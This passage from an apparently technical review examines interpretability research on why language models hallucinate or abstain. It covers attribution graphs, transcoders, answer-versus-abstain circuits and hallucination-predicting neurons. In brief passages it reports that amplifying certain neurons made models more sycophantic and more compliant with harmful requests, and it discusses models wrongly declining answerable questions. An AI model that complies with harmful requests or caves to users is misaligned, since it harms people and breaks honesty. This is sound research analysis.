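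Saved copies of a model from successive points in chat training would help show whether training reuses an existing signal for known names or builds one. Researchers could measure, in each copy, how well the activations separate known from unknown names and how often the model abstains on each group. If training reuses an existing signal, the separation should be strong from the start, and abstention should rise as later layers begin to respond to the signal. If training builds the signal, separation and abstention should rise together.

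How abstention changes over the course of chat training could also show whether it is a default or a response triggered by unfamiliar names. If it is a default, abstention might first rise on all questions and then fall on those about familiar names, as the model learns what should suppress it. If unfamiliar names trigger it, abstention might rise only on questions about those names.

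## Repetitions in open models and the limits of the tools

Outside researchers can't trace the circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku because Anthropic does not publish the model's parameters, but they can apply the method to open models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced a public library that draws attribution graphs for these models, and *Circuit-Tracer* (2025), the paper on the library, reports tests on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

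An independent researcher used this library to repeat the comparison of Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin in the base version of Gemma 2 2B. The researcher reported the results in an informal forum post, without peer review, and tested only a few prompts. Still, the results are a useful test of how well the method works outside Anthropic.

### Jordan and Batkin in a base model

The researcher used ready-made transcoders with about 16,000 features for each of Gemma's 26 layers. Each transcoder approximates a single MLP layer, unlike the cross-layer transcoders that Anthropic trained for Claude. The prompts were unfinished sentences, because a base model tends to follow a question mark with a line break.

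| Unfinished sentence | Likeliest next word after the real name | Likeliest next word after the invented name |
|---|---|---|
| … plays the sport of | Michael Jordan: "basketball", 72.8% | Michael Batkin: "golf", 12.1% |
| … is located in | The Eiffel Tower: "Paris", 47.1% | The Glorpnax Tower: "the", 70.9% |
| … was the president of | Barack Obama: "the", 87.4% | Zarkon Helmfist: "the", 79.2% |
| … is famous for discovering | Albert Einstein: "the", 59.7% | Professor Quixley: "the", 43.9% |
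| … plays for the team | Lionel Messi: "of", 20.1% | Darko Plivnic: "of", 38.9% |

The researcher considers the real and invented names clearly different in all five pairs. In three of them, though, the most likely next word is the same for both names because grammar determines it. Only the first two rows show the model retrieving a fact immediately. "Glorpnax" is also obviously invented, so the Batkin prompt is the fairer test.

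The researcher then found 4,697 features that were active on the Jordan prompt but inactive on the Batkin prompt, and switched them on while the model processed the Batkin prompt.

| Strength of the added features | Probability of "basketball" | Likeliest next word |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 3.4% | "golf", 12.1% |
| 1× | 8.7% | "golf", 14.4% |
| 2× | 12.5% | "basketball", 12.5% |
| 5× | 1.6% | "course", 28.3% |
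| 10× | 0.6% | "course", 23.3% |

At twice their strength, the features made basketball the model's first guess. At five times, the output broke down and the first guess was "course", probably because it completes the common phrase "of course", which has nothing to do with either athlete.

### Adding an answer or lifting a gate

The researcher concludes that name-recognition features are enough to cause a hallucination, but the experiment supports only a weaker claim, because the 4,697 added features include far more than recognition. They make up about four-fifths of the 5,804 features active on the Jordan prompt. Some presumably stand for basketball, the NBA or Chicago, and copying them onto the Batkin prompt would make "basketball" more likely even if the model had no signal for familiarity.

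The misfire account predicts instead that recognition removes an obstacle to answering, and the model then gives whatever answer it already favours. This is roughly what happened in Claude, where strengthening the "known answer" features brought out chess, the sport it already favoured for Batkin. In Gemma, however, the word that gained most was the one tied to the person whose features the researcher had copied.

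A base model also has no default abstention for a familiarity signal to suppress. Gemma already guessed golf for Batkin, much as Claude guessed pickleball in plain text. The chat version of Gemma 2 2B declines about a third of questions about unknown names, so it would be a better place to look for the circuit.

Two changes to the experiment would distinguish between the explanations. The researcher could copy features from a prompt about a famous tennis player. If "tennis" rose and "basketball" did not, the features would be carrying information about the sport. The researcher could also copy only the features that many famous names share, which should contain little about any one sport. If the model then became more confident in its own guess of golf, that would be evidence for a general familiarity signal.

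The probability of "basketball" differs by 69.4 percentage points between the two prompts (72.8% versus 3.4%). Adding four-fifths of Jordan's active features at their original strength closed 5.3 points of this gap, or about 8%, and doubling their strength closed 13% of it. Several things could account for the rest. Batkin's own features were still active and may have interfered. The transcoders also miss part of what the MLP layers compute, and the change may not have reproduced what attention heads read from Jordan's name.

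### Two controls that failed, and how much they show

The researcher also removed features from the Jordan prompt to test whether the model needed them. Removing all 4,697 Jordan-only features lowered the probability of "basketball" from 72.8% to 42.3%, a drop of about 30 points. Removing 4,697 random features lowered it by 29.2 points on average. The researcher takes this to mean that removing so many features disrupts the model generally and doesn't isolate a circuit for Jordan.

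This control is less informative than it looks. Removing an inactive feature changes nothing, so the random features must have come mostly from the 5,804 that were active on the prompt. Only about 1,100 of those were not Jordan-only. If both counts are of the same kind, a random set of 4,697 active features must therefore contain at least

$$4{,}697 - (5{,}804 - 4{,}697) = 3{,}590$$

of the Jordan-only ones, or 76% of the set. Two treatments that remove mostly the same features will have similar effects whether or not a Jordan circuit exists. The experiment fails to show that these features are special, but it doesn't show that they are ordinary either. A fairer control would remove a few hundred Jordan-only features and compare them with a few hundred of the other active ones.

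In another test, the researcher looked for features that were active on Jordan, Obama and Einstein but on none of the invented names, and found 106. They were concentrated in layers 4 to 10, close to the layers where Ferrando and colleagues found their best features. These features were the closest the experiment came to a general signal for known names. Removing them lowered the probability by 1.8 points, while removing 535 random features lowered it by an average of 7.0 points.

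But the random set was five times as large, and the shared features had slightly more effect each, at 0.017 points against 0.013. The two sets would be comparable in size if the 106 shared features were each active at about five tokens, giving some 530 activations to remove, but the post doesn't explain why it used 535. The test is therefore no evidence that the model relies heavily on the shared features for this answer. The misfire account would also predict a small effect here, because recognition is supposed to control whether the model answers, and this prompt measures which answer it gives.

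Invented names activated more features than real ones in all five pairs, with 7,035 for Batkin and 5,804 for Jordan. This resembles Brzezinka's starting idea that recall concentrates activity in a few neurons and invention spreads it out, but the counts are for whole prompts, and unfamiliar names often split into more tokens. The Jordan prompt has seven token positions, counting the start marker, with an average of about 830 active features each. One extra token in "Batkin" would therefore explain about two-thirds of the difference.

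The researcher repeated some of the tests in Arabic, where the model broke down at lower strengths. Copying Jordan's features onto an Arabic version of the Batkin prompt helped at their original strength but ruined the output at twice that strength. The target word was the Arabic for "ball", which begins the names of several sports, so it only loosely measures basketball. When asked in Arabic where the Eiffel Tower is, the model favoured Dubai, and copying the tower's features onto an invented tower raised the probability of Dubai from 2.8% to 7.5%. Features specific to a familiar name can evidently push a model towards a wrong fact as well as a right one. Gemma's limited training in Arabic could explain both findings.

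### What the transcoders fail to reproduce

Some of these problems come from one small experiment, but others come from the method. The most basic of these is reconstruction error, the part of the model's activity that the transcoder misses, which enters the graph as untraceable error terms. Ameisen and colleagues reduced it to about 11.5% on their 18-layer model, roughly half the error on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

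Errors matter more in longer chains. Suppose that features and prompt tokens supply a share $c$ of the input to every node, with error terms supplying the rest. On a path of $n$ steps, the share of the influence that traces all the way back to the prompt is then roughly

$$R = c^{\,n}$$

Ameisen and colleagues published both kinds of score for one example prompt in the 18-layer model, and average path lengths for another. Combining these figures is only approximate, but the formula fits fairly well.

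| Transcoder | Share of direct input explained | Average path length | $c^{\,n}$ | Measured share traced back to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 2.3 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| One per layer | 0.78 | 3.7 | 0.40 | 0.37 |

The Gemma repetition used one transcoder per layer, so its graphs probably leave more of the influence unexplained than Anthropic's method would on the same model. The misfire account involves a fairly long chain, from the name through a familiarity signal and a "can't answer" signal to the opening of the reply, and the graphs can miss some of the influence at each step.

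Error terms can dominate when the text is unusual. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude a request for malware in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error terms, and they could not trace the source of the safety refusal. An invented surname is far less unusual, but the transcoder may still describe it less completely than a familiar one, which could make the two graphs look more different than the computations are. Comparing the share of error terms at "Jordan" and "Batkin" would show whether the transcoder describes familiar names more completely.

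Lower reconstruction error does not guarantee that a replacement model behaves more like the original. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original model and the local replacement model, and the effects differed one layer later. The directions of the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the normalised error was about 0.4. Larger dictionaries reconstruct the MLP outputs more accurately, but over more layers they matched the direction of the effects slightly less well and the size much less well. The researchers suspect that the sizes are wrong because the replacement model keeps the rescaling factors frozen.

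### Attention and silent features

An attribution graph takes the attention weights as given, so it sometimes omits the part of the computation that matters. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that is active after the label "(b)", which is accurate but doesn't explain how the model identified option B, 1945, as correct. They then found three features that are active on correct options, and interventions confirmed that these features matter. The model presumably made its choice by attending to those options. This limitation also matters for questions about names, because the features for known and unknown names in Gemma 2 change attention too.

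The public library *circuit-tracer* leaves out inactive features, as Anthropic's own graphs do by default. Its documentation describes computing effects only for non-zero features, error terms and input tokens. Anyone who traces only the Jordan prompt with default settings will see a path to "basketball" but no sign that an apology was suppressed.

Comparing the Jordan and Batkin prompts revealed suppressed features in Claude, but this method would miss any feature that is inactive on both prompts. For example, if a model had a feature for "this fact is missing" that was suppressed in one way when it recognized a famous name and in another when it didn't recognize a name, neither prompt's graph would contain that feature. Ameisen and colleagues suggest a more general search, removing active features one at a time and recording which inactive ones switch on.

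### Features that depend on the dictionary

The features that a sparse autoencoder or transcoder finds in a model depend partly on the size of its dictionary. With a larger dictionary, a general feature often splits into several narrow ones. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, and features became less general as the dictionary grew. Narrow features can also replace a general feature on some inputs, so a feature for American cities might be active on all of them except New York and Los Angeles.

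Something similar could affect a feature for known names. If a very famous person has a dedicated feature, the general one may stay inactive on that person's name, so its inactivity would not indicate whether the name is familiar. Splitting could also explain why pushing up the "unknown name" group in Claude failed on the Jordan question. Researchers found the features in this group on particular prompts and grouped them by hand. If different features mark unfamiliarity for different names, pushing up the group from the Batkin prompt might not reproduce what the model does for an unfamiliar name elsewhere.

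Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested whether circuit tracing recovers a circuit that researchers had already found by other means. Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on GPT-2 Small. The full replacement model chose the right token 59% of the time, which Goodfire considers in line with Anthropic's results. In the test, the model had to complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had shown in 2023 that certain neurons in this model raise the scores of years after the starting year and lower those of earlier ones.

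The transcoder had features that do something like this, but less cleanly than the neurons. Its most influential feature for the answer "18" favoured large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, so it could promote 62 after a war that began in 1790. Another affected the output only when the starting year was 11. A third, ranked 14th of 137, favoured small years, the opposite of what the task requires. Several features also looked different depending on the test. The text that activated one of them suggested that it compared years, but its direct effect on the output hardly depended on the starting year. Goodfire could not explain the mismatch.

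Goodfire chose the features from a single prompt and suspects that pooling many prompts would have given a cleaner circuit. The evidence for the "can't answer" circuit in Claude comes from a handful of prompts, and researchers labeled its groups of features largely by the texts that activate them. If such labels can fail to predict a feature's effect even in Goodfire's simple circuit, researchers should test the labels in Claude on many more names.

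### Do features for answerability generalise?

Ferrando and colleagues required a feature to work on four types of name. Heindrich and colleagues examined what can go wrong with a narrower search. They took 2,000 questions about short passages, half of them unanswerable from the passage, and searched a chat version of Gemma 2 for features that separated the two halves. They then tested the best features on other kinds of question without choosing new ones.

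On the original kind of question, the best features were right about 80% of the time, and a linear probe about 90%. Several features and the probe could also tell whether an equation contained an undefined variable, but the features and the probe did badly on yes/no questions about passages. Combining up to five features improved accuracy on the original questions but did not beat the best single feature on new ones. Rewording the prompt made little difference, so the problem seems to lie in the type of question.

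Heindrich and colleagues' celebrity test is closest to the question about known names. Each prompt mentions an article about an actor and asks whether the model knows the actor's age. The known names came from the 1,000 most popular actors since 1990, and the unknown ones combined common first names and surnames. In one layer, the features chosen on passages did worse on this test than on any other. But when they searched the same layer using the celebrity questions, they found features that were right more than 80% of the time, which the search on passages had missed.

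This is partly to be expected, because whether a passage contains an answer and whether an actor is famous are different properties, and a model need not represent them with one feature. Still, the result is evidence against treating a feature as a general sign that the model "can't answer" when researchers have tested it on only one kind of question. Heindrich and colleagues also based the celebrity labels on fame alone, without checking whether the model could recall each actor's age.

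Performance was lower in Gemma 2 2B and in the base models, where the best features reached only about 70%. The researchers also tried some of the autoencoders available for Llama 3 and found no features for answerability. They note that the features depend heavily on the autoencoder's training method and data. Failure to find a feature may therefore be due more to the autoencoder than to the model.

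A direction need not come from a dictionary. In a large benchmark on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, plain prompting steered the models better than any method that changed their activations. The difference between two average vectors worked best for detecting concepts, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive on either task. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes this ranking, stating in its full title that autoencoders "can outperform simple baselines". But the ranking fits the results of Che and Li, who moved abstention much further at natural strengths with a difference of averages than with a single autoencoder feature.

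### Reading the neurons directly

Dictionaries became popular because individual neurons, the units inside an MLP layer, seemed to respond to unrelated things. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are readable, in models with up to trillions of parameters, and that researchers had misread the classic examples of muddled neurons. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. According to Cammarata, it detects a pointed V shape that they share.

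Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata could interpret 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL in 2023. With newer AI tools, he estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The margin of error for that sample is only about four points, but the two figures came from different tools and standards, so the rise doesn't measure progress on one fixed test. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports a similar audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, in which about 90% of the units examined did one main job, 7% did two and 2 to 4% were still unexplained.

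Cammarata presents the essay as informal and its thesis as a working hypothesis. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but not a major change to the field's outlook, and he considers its definition of a single-meaning neuron too loose. He also worries that understanding some of what a neuron does won't guarantee a complete picture, because neurons may mean something different in combination. For example, researchers could correctly label a neuron for basketball and another for unfamiliar surnames and still not know how the two combine to make a model abstain.

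Two other papers reach similar conclusions to the essay. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the essay's technical companion, describes neurons as sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) finds that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as autoencoder features, and introduces a method for tracing circuits through the neurons themselves.

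Neurons are attractive for explaining invented answers because they are part of the model. A graph of neurons needs no imitation of the MLP layers, so it avoids reconstruction error and does not depend on a particular dictionary. It would still have to account for attention and for inactive neurons. It would also not replace the name features in Gemma, which are directions in the residual stream, where there are no neurons.

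A good check on the circuit would be to trace the Batkin and Jordan questions through a chat model's neurons and then through a transcoder. If both methods showed familiar names inhibiting the same apology, the inhibition would probably not be an artefact of either.

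## Components for answering and abstaining in ten open models

The studies of Gemma 2 and Claude examined how familiar and unfamiliar names change the reply. Nguyen and colleagues instead looked for the parts of a chat model that tip it towards answering or abstaining, whatever the question is about. They studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, two sizes from each of five families: Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3, Llama 3, Ministral 3 and Phi-4. They describe hallucination as a failure of control rather than of knowledge, in which the model answers despite internal signs that it should not.

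### The margin between answering and abstaining

A chat model's first token usually indicates whether it will answer. Nguyen and colleagues therefore divided the vocabulary into two sets. The abstention set contains 17 tokens that open an admission of ignorance, such as "I" (as in "I don't know"), "Unfortunately" and "Unclear". They collected these tokens from the models' own replies to unanswerable questions and had paid annotators check them. Every other token belongs to the answering set. If $z_t(x)$ is the score, or logit, of token $t$ as the first token of the reply to question $x$, the commit-abstain margin is

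$$\Delta(x) = \max_{t \in \text{answering}} z_t(x) - \max_{t \in \text{abstaining}} z_t(x)$$

A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. If "The" scores 14.0 and "I" scores 12.5, the margin is 1.5, and "The" is about 4.5 times as probable. The sign of the margin matched whether the full reply answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases. Most of the mismatches were replies that began as an answer and then abstained.

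The margin can be split into parts because the final vector is the sum of everything that the attention heads and MLP layers have written into the residual stream. If component $k$ writes the vector $c_k(x)$, and $u_t$ is the direction that the model uses to score token $t$, then

$$\Delta(x) = \kappa(x) + \sum_k v_k(x), \qquad v_k(x) = (u_{c^*} - u_{a^*}) \cdot c_k(x)$$

Here $c^*$ and $a^*$ are the best answering and abstaining tokens, and $\kappa(x)$ covers the starting vector and constants. As in attribution graphs, the sum is exact only if the final rescaling factor stays frozen. An invented question about an unknown fact could give these contributions:

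| Invented component | Contribution | Running margin |
|---|---|---|
| Starting vector and constants | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| Early attention head | +1.0 | 1.5 |
| Early MLP layer | +2.0 | 3.5 |
| Middle attention head | +1.5 | 5.0 |
| Late MLP layer | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| Late attention head | −1.0 | 1.5 |

The two late components push towards abstaining, but the margin is still positive at the end, so the model answers.

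Each contribution counts only a component's direct effect on the final score. If an early head works by switching off something in a later MLP layer, the change appears in that layer's contribution.

### Mistakes in both directions

Nguyen and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each of three data sets, half of them unanswerable:

- KUQ has open questions without a definitive answer, such as unsolved problems and future events.
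- SQuAD 2.0 gives a passage and asks a plausible question that the passage does not answer.
- MuSiQue needs several documents combined, and its unanswerable questions lack one of them.

They measured how well the margin separates answerable from unanswerable questions and how often its sign is wrong. The figures below are their results averaged over the ten models.

| Data set | AUROC of the margin | Unanswerable, but the model leans to answer | Answerable, but the model leans to abstain |
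|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | 0.789 | 33% | 24% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.786 | 39% | 22% |
| MuSiQue | 0.858 | 10% | 42% |
| All three | 0.811 | 27% | 29% |

The margin predicts better than chance whether a question has an answer, in every model and on every data set, so the models' internal states carry some information about this. Yet the models often lean towards answering questions that have no answer, which Nguyen and colleagues call unsupported commitment.

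The opposite error, abstaining on answerable questions, is just as common. Llama 3.1 8B leans towards abstaining on 74% of the MuSiQue questions it could answer from the documents, compared with 29% on KUQ. A single model can lean either way depending on the kind of question.

### Finding the components with gates

To find the components behind the decision, Nguyen and colleagues gave heads and MLP layers a gate $G$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies the component's output. A gate at 0 removes the component and a gate at 1 leaves it unchanged. They trained only the gates and kept the model's own parameters fixed. With $y = 1$ for answerable questions and $y = 0$ for unanswerable ones, the loss over a batch of $B$ questions is

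$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_x (2y - 1)\,\Delta(x \mid G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_k g_k$$

Here $g_k$ is the number that a sigmoid function turns into the gate $G_k$, held between −4 and 4 in the second term. The first term rewards a high margin on answerable questions and a low one on unanswerable questions. The second puts pressure on all the gates at once, and its direction depends on the sign of $\lambda$. The procedure has three phases:

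1. With $\lambda = 0$, the gates learn only to separate the two kinds of question.
2. Starting from those gates, a positive $\lambda$ pushes every gate open. A component promotes abstention if its gate nevertheless stays below 0.5.
3. Starting again from the gates of the first phase, a negative $\lambda$ pushes every gate shut. A component promotes answering if its gate stays above 0.5.

If a component's gate follows the pressure in both directions, the component matters little for the distinction. The researchers repeated the procedure from ten random starts and kept only components that received the same label in at least eight runs.

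Nguyen and colleagues call the remaining components the Commit-Abstain Circuit. The circuit contains a median of 5.2% of a model's components, ranging from 2.0% in Gemma 3 12B to 11.8% in Gemma 3 4B. About a quarter of them are MLP layers. The circuit's contributions have the same sign as the full margin on 88% of questions. To save computing time, they gated only the 72 to 87 most promising components in each model, which could have made the circuit look small. When they gated up to four times as many in three of the models, the circuit gained at most two components of either kind.

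The procedure labels a component by comparing its contributions on the two kinds of question, so the label doesn't show which way the component pushes overall. The second row of this table is an example from Nguyen and colleagues, and the others are invented.

| Average contribution, answerable | Average contribution, unanswerable | Difference | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1.5 | +0.3 | +1.2 | Promotes answering |
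| +0.3 | +1.5 | −1.2 | Promotes abstention |
| −0.4 | −2.0 | +1.6 | Promotes answering |
| +2.0 | +2.0 | 0 | None |

The component in the second row pushes towards an answer on every question but is labelled "promotes abstention", because closing its gate helps most where the model should abstain. The third row shows the reverse. The fourth row matters most for the idea of a default. A component that pushes towards answering by the same amount on every question would plainly be a default, but the gates would not identify it.

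### Early pushes to answer, late pushes to abstain

Nguyen and colleagues also followed the running margin through the layers on unanswerable questions. The margin rises for the first 80% of the depth whether the model ends up answering or declining. If the model declines, the margin then drops sharply below zero. If it wrongly answers, the margin keeps rising until about 90% of the depth, then drops too little for the model to decline.

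The positions of the circuit's components fit this order. At 80% of the depth, the models have on average 1.8 answer-promoting components for each abstention-promoting one, and by the last layer the two kinds are about equal in number. The ratio at 80% depth is 3.4 in Llama 3.2 3B but only 1.1 in both Gemma 3 models.

The paper's two case studies don't follow the pattern closely. In the first, Llama 3.2 3B is asked whether simple tools and data sharing could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis, and it replies that they could. A single MLP layer, number 19 of 28, contributes +8.3 to the final margin of +7.9 and causes the model to answer. KUQ labels the question unanswerable, but many readers would find the reply reasonable. In the second, Ministral 3B answers a question about a Scottish election that misdescribes the passage. The circuit's contributions add up to −5.2,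 strongly in favour of abstaining, but the rest of the network adds about +6.6, so the model answers. Because much of the push to answer comes from outside the circuit, this error isn't well described as a late correction that falls short.

### Removing and amplifying the components

Nguyen and colleagues tested the circuit by removing one group of components at a time and counting how many of 1,500 held-out questions switched sides of the margin.

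| Components removed | Changed to answering | Changed to abstaining | Change in the margin's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention-promoting | 17.1% | 7.8% | −0.03 |
| Answer-promoting | 31.7% | 3.4% | −0.17 |

Removing the abstention-promoting group moved more questions towards an answer, as expected. Removing the answer-promoting group had the same effect, but stronger, which Nguyen and colleagues call counterintuitive. They conclude that these components maintain the difference between answerable and unanswerable questions, so without them the margin no longer separates the two. The fall in AUROC supports this, since removing random groups of the same size lowered it by only 0.069.

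The average combines two groups of models with different results. In five of the ten, removing the answer-promoting group moved 45 to 60% of all questions to the answering side. In the other five it moved 3 to 18%, and in Gemma 3 4B more questions moved towards abstaining than towards answering. The 59.7% reported for Llama 3.2 3B conflicts with test results elsewhere in the paper, which imply that the model initially leaned towards abstaining on only about 54% of the questions.

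The labels could explain part of the result. If many "answer-promoting" components resemble the third row of the table above, they push towards abstaining on every question, and most strongly on the unanswerable ones. Removing them would then raise the margin on every question and make answerable and unanswerable questions harder to tell apart, as happened here.

The amplification test rules this out as a complete explanation. Nguyen and colleagues multiplied the output of the answer-promoting group by a factor $\alpha$ on answerable questions that the model had wrongly declined, and did the same to the abstention-promoting group on unanswerable questions that it had wrongly answered. The table gives the resulting error rates as shares of all answerable or all unanswerable questions, averaged over the ten models.

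| Factor $\alpha$ | Answerable questions declined, answer-promoting group amplified | Unanswerable questions answered, abstention-promoting group amplified |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 32% | 30% |
| 3 | 21% | 20% |
| 10 | 6% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 26% |

When amplified by up to a factor of 3, both groups do what their labels suggest. Removing the answer-promoting group also made the model answer more often, as it would if the group mostly pushed towards abstaining. But in that case, amplifying the group should have made the model decline more often, and the model answered more often instead. The group's effect therefore cannot be a simple sum of contributions.

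When the components are scaled up by more than a factor of 3, the two groups have different effects. Nguyen and colleagues explain that a very large component outweighs everything else in the residual stream. Because the next layer rescales the vector, it in effect receives only that component's direction. They infer that the answer-promoting direction can make the model answer by itself, while the abstention-promoting direction works only as a correction to the rest of the stream.

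General disruption could produce the same asymmetry. The abstaining set has 17 tokens, and the answering set has the rest of the vocabulary. If an extreme intervention scrambles the scores, the top token will almost certainly be an answering one, even if the reply it begins is nonsense. The results for the abstention-promoting group are consistent with this. In eight of the ten models, amplifying the group 1,000 times changed the error rate by no more than about two points, as if the model had lost the ability to abstain. The same bias toward answering tokens could have inflated the removal results. The researchers compared removals with random components but report no such comparison for amplification, which would test whether general disruption explains the asymmetry.

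### A trained rule for when to abstain

Summing the components' contributions may lose information, so Nguyen and colleagues trained a small neural network on the individual contribution of each component in the circuit (16 to 64 per model), along with a few summary figures. The network predicts the probability that the question is answerable before the model has written anything, and the rule abstains if that probability is below a calibrated threshold.

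| Rule | Average AUROC | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain if the margin is below zero | 0.782 | 69% |
| Small network reading random other components | 0.757 | 69% |
| HaMI | 0.838 | 79% |
| Small network reading the circuit | 0.864 | 81% |

The network's accuracy is 12.2 points higher than the plain margin's. Part of this gain comes from training on labelled questions, which the margin does not use, but moving the margin's threshold could hardly close the gap. If the margins for the two kinds of question follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.782 corresponds to an accuracy of at most about 71%. A simple linear classifier on the same contributions gained 10.6 points, so most of the improvement comes from using the components separately.

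The strongest competing detector was HaMI, an earlier method that reads a model's internal states at selected tokens of its reply. On average it was only about two points less accurate than the circuit's network, and it was more accurate in some individual tests. The circuit's network won 20 of the 30 accuracy comparisons. Its practical advantage is that it doesn't need a finished reply.

The rule reduces wrong refusals much more than it reduces invented answers. The share of answerable questions that the models wrongly declined fell from 32.0% to 12.7%, while the share of unanswerable questions that they wrongly answered fell only from about 30% to about 25%. The second pair of figures is calculated from the accuracy, which is possible because the test sets are balanced.

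Without further training, the network also beat the plain margin on two new data sets, by 6.9 points on average. Nguyen and colleagues also found circuits in Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 35B, and networks trained on these gained 6.3 points. They don't report how the margin develops through the larger models' layers.

### A default to answer or a default to abstain

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the chat format seems to activate the "can't answer" features, and a familiar name switches them off. The ten open models seem to do the reverse, because a push to answer builds up first and abstention follows as a correction. This contrast suggests, but does not establish, that Claude abstains by default and the open models answer by default.

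The order of the layers can't show that the ten models answer by default, because a model that abstains by default could produce much the same pattern. Suppose an open model had Claude's circuit, with "can't answer" features that write to the output in late layers. On the question about the invented athlete Michael Batkin, the sports route would first raise the scores of sports, and the late "can't answer" features would then pull the margin below zero. On the question about Michael Jordan, the recognised name would have switched those features off, so the margin would only rise. A plot of the two margins would show a push to answer, followed on the Batkin question by a late correction.

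The gates can't show a model's starting state either. The chat format is the same for answerable and unanswerable questions, so a component that only added a constant push from the format toward answering or abstaining would affect both kinds equally and stay out of the circuit. Nguyen and colleagues set out to explain how models treat the two kinds of question differently, and their method suits that purpose better than finding a starting state.

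Behaviour is more direct evidence, and it varies with the model and the question. The Polish Bielik models and Qwen3-1.7B seem to answer by default, since they hardly ever decline questions about obscure subjects. The ten models that Nguyen and colleagues studied decline about half of the questions, which is roughly the right proportion. Refusal training teaches some models to decline far more readily than others, and this could account for much of the variation even if the models have the same type of circuit. Size may matter as well, though Anthropic has not published the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

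The questions also differ greatly. The account of Claude concerns what a model has stored about a named subject, while the three data sets mostly test something else. In the question about the Scottish election, the Labour Party is a familiar name, but recognising it does not help a model notice that the question misdescribes the passage. A wrong answer to the Karpathy question would not count as the kind of error that Nguyen and colleagues study, because the question has correct answers and they expressly exclude wrong answers to answerable questions. Their results therefore neither confirm nor contradict the idea that familiarity switches off abstention.

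The units of analysis also differ. An MLP layer can contain both "can't answer" features and features that suppress them, and its contribution to the margin is only the net effect. A small negative contribution from a late MLP layer might therefore be a weak push to abstain, or a strong one that other features in the layer mostly cancel. Lindsey and colleagues could see one group of features inhibit another in Claude because the transcoder separates them.

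Measuring the margin on questions about names would make the evidence from the open models comparable with the evidence from Claude. The open models would share Claude's default of abstaining if, on a chat prompt with an unfamiliar but harmless name or no factual question, some components still pushed strongly towards the 17 abstaining tokens and others cancelled that push.

### Neurons that predict hallucination

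A smaller unit than the MLP layer is the single neuron. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for neurons that predict false answers in six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They sampled ten answers to each of many trivia questions and kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without declining. For each neuron $j$ and token $t$, they then measured the length of what the neuron writes, $h_t^{(j)}$, relative to the whole output of its MLP layer, $h_t$:

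$$\text{CETT}_{j,t} = \frac{\lVert h_t^{(j)} \rVert_2}{\lVert h_t \rVert_2}$$

If the layer's output has length 10 and one neuron's part has length 2, that neuron's value is 0.2. The researchers averaged these values over the tokens that state the answer and trained a linear classifier on the averages to tell wrong answers from right ones. A penalty on the size of the weights forced most of them to zero. The neurons that kept a positive weight, fewer than one in a thousand in every model, are called "H-Neurons".

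The classifiers labeled 70 to 84% of trivia answers correctly, compared with 56 to 68% for the same number of random neurons. In most models they also worked on questions about invented things, such as a medicine that does not exist. On these questions, accuracy was 96.7% for Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 69.6% for random neurons, but only 43.1% for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 50.6% for random neurons.

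Gao and colleagues then multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. Larger factors generally made the models more willing to accept false premises, follow misleading text in the prompt, give up a correct answer when a user objected, and comply with harmful requests. The researchers conclude that the neurons represent over-compliance, a general tendency to satisfy the user that includes answering when the model should abstain. The classifiers also performed above chance on the base versions of the models, so this tendency may predate chat training.

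Over-compliance resembles a default to answer, and the last of the four effects links it to safety refusal as well as abstention. But the evidence concerns a later stage than the margin does, because the neurons come from tokens in the middle of an answer, after the choice between answering and abstaining. Raising the rate of compliance is also different from raising the rate of false answers to factual questions, and three follow-up studies found little effect on false answers.

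Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained such classifiers in six domains, from trivia to law and computer code, using five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain but 0.563 on a different domain, not far above chance. The drop may overstate how poorly the classifiers generalize, since several of the tasks ask for a judgment, such as whether a financial sentence sounds positive, and a wrong judgment is not an invented fact. In a separate test on three of the models, setting the neurons to zero changed the rate of wrong answers by only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance, and tripling their activations had no larger effect.

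In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested four models on medical exam and research questions. Their probes predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.86, but the signal was spread widely across neurons. Specially selected neurons beat random ones only in groups of fewer than about 50, and in BioMistral-7B, 500 random neurons reached 0.807, compared with 0.808 for the best probe. Changing the most predictive neurons did not reliably control the false answers.

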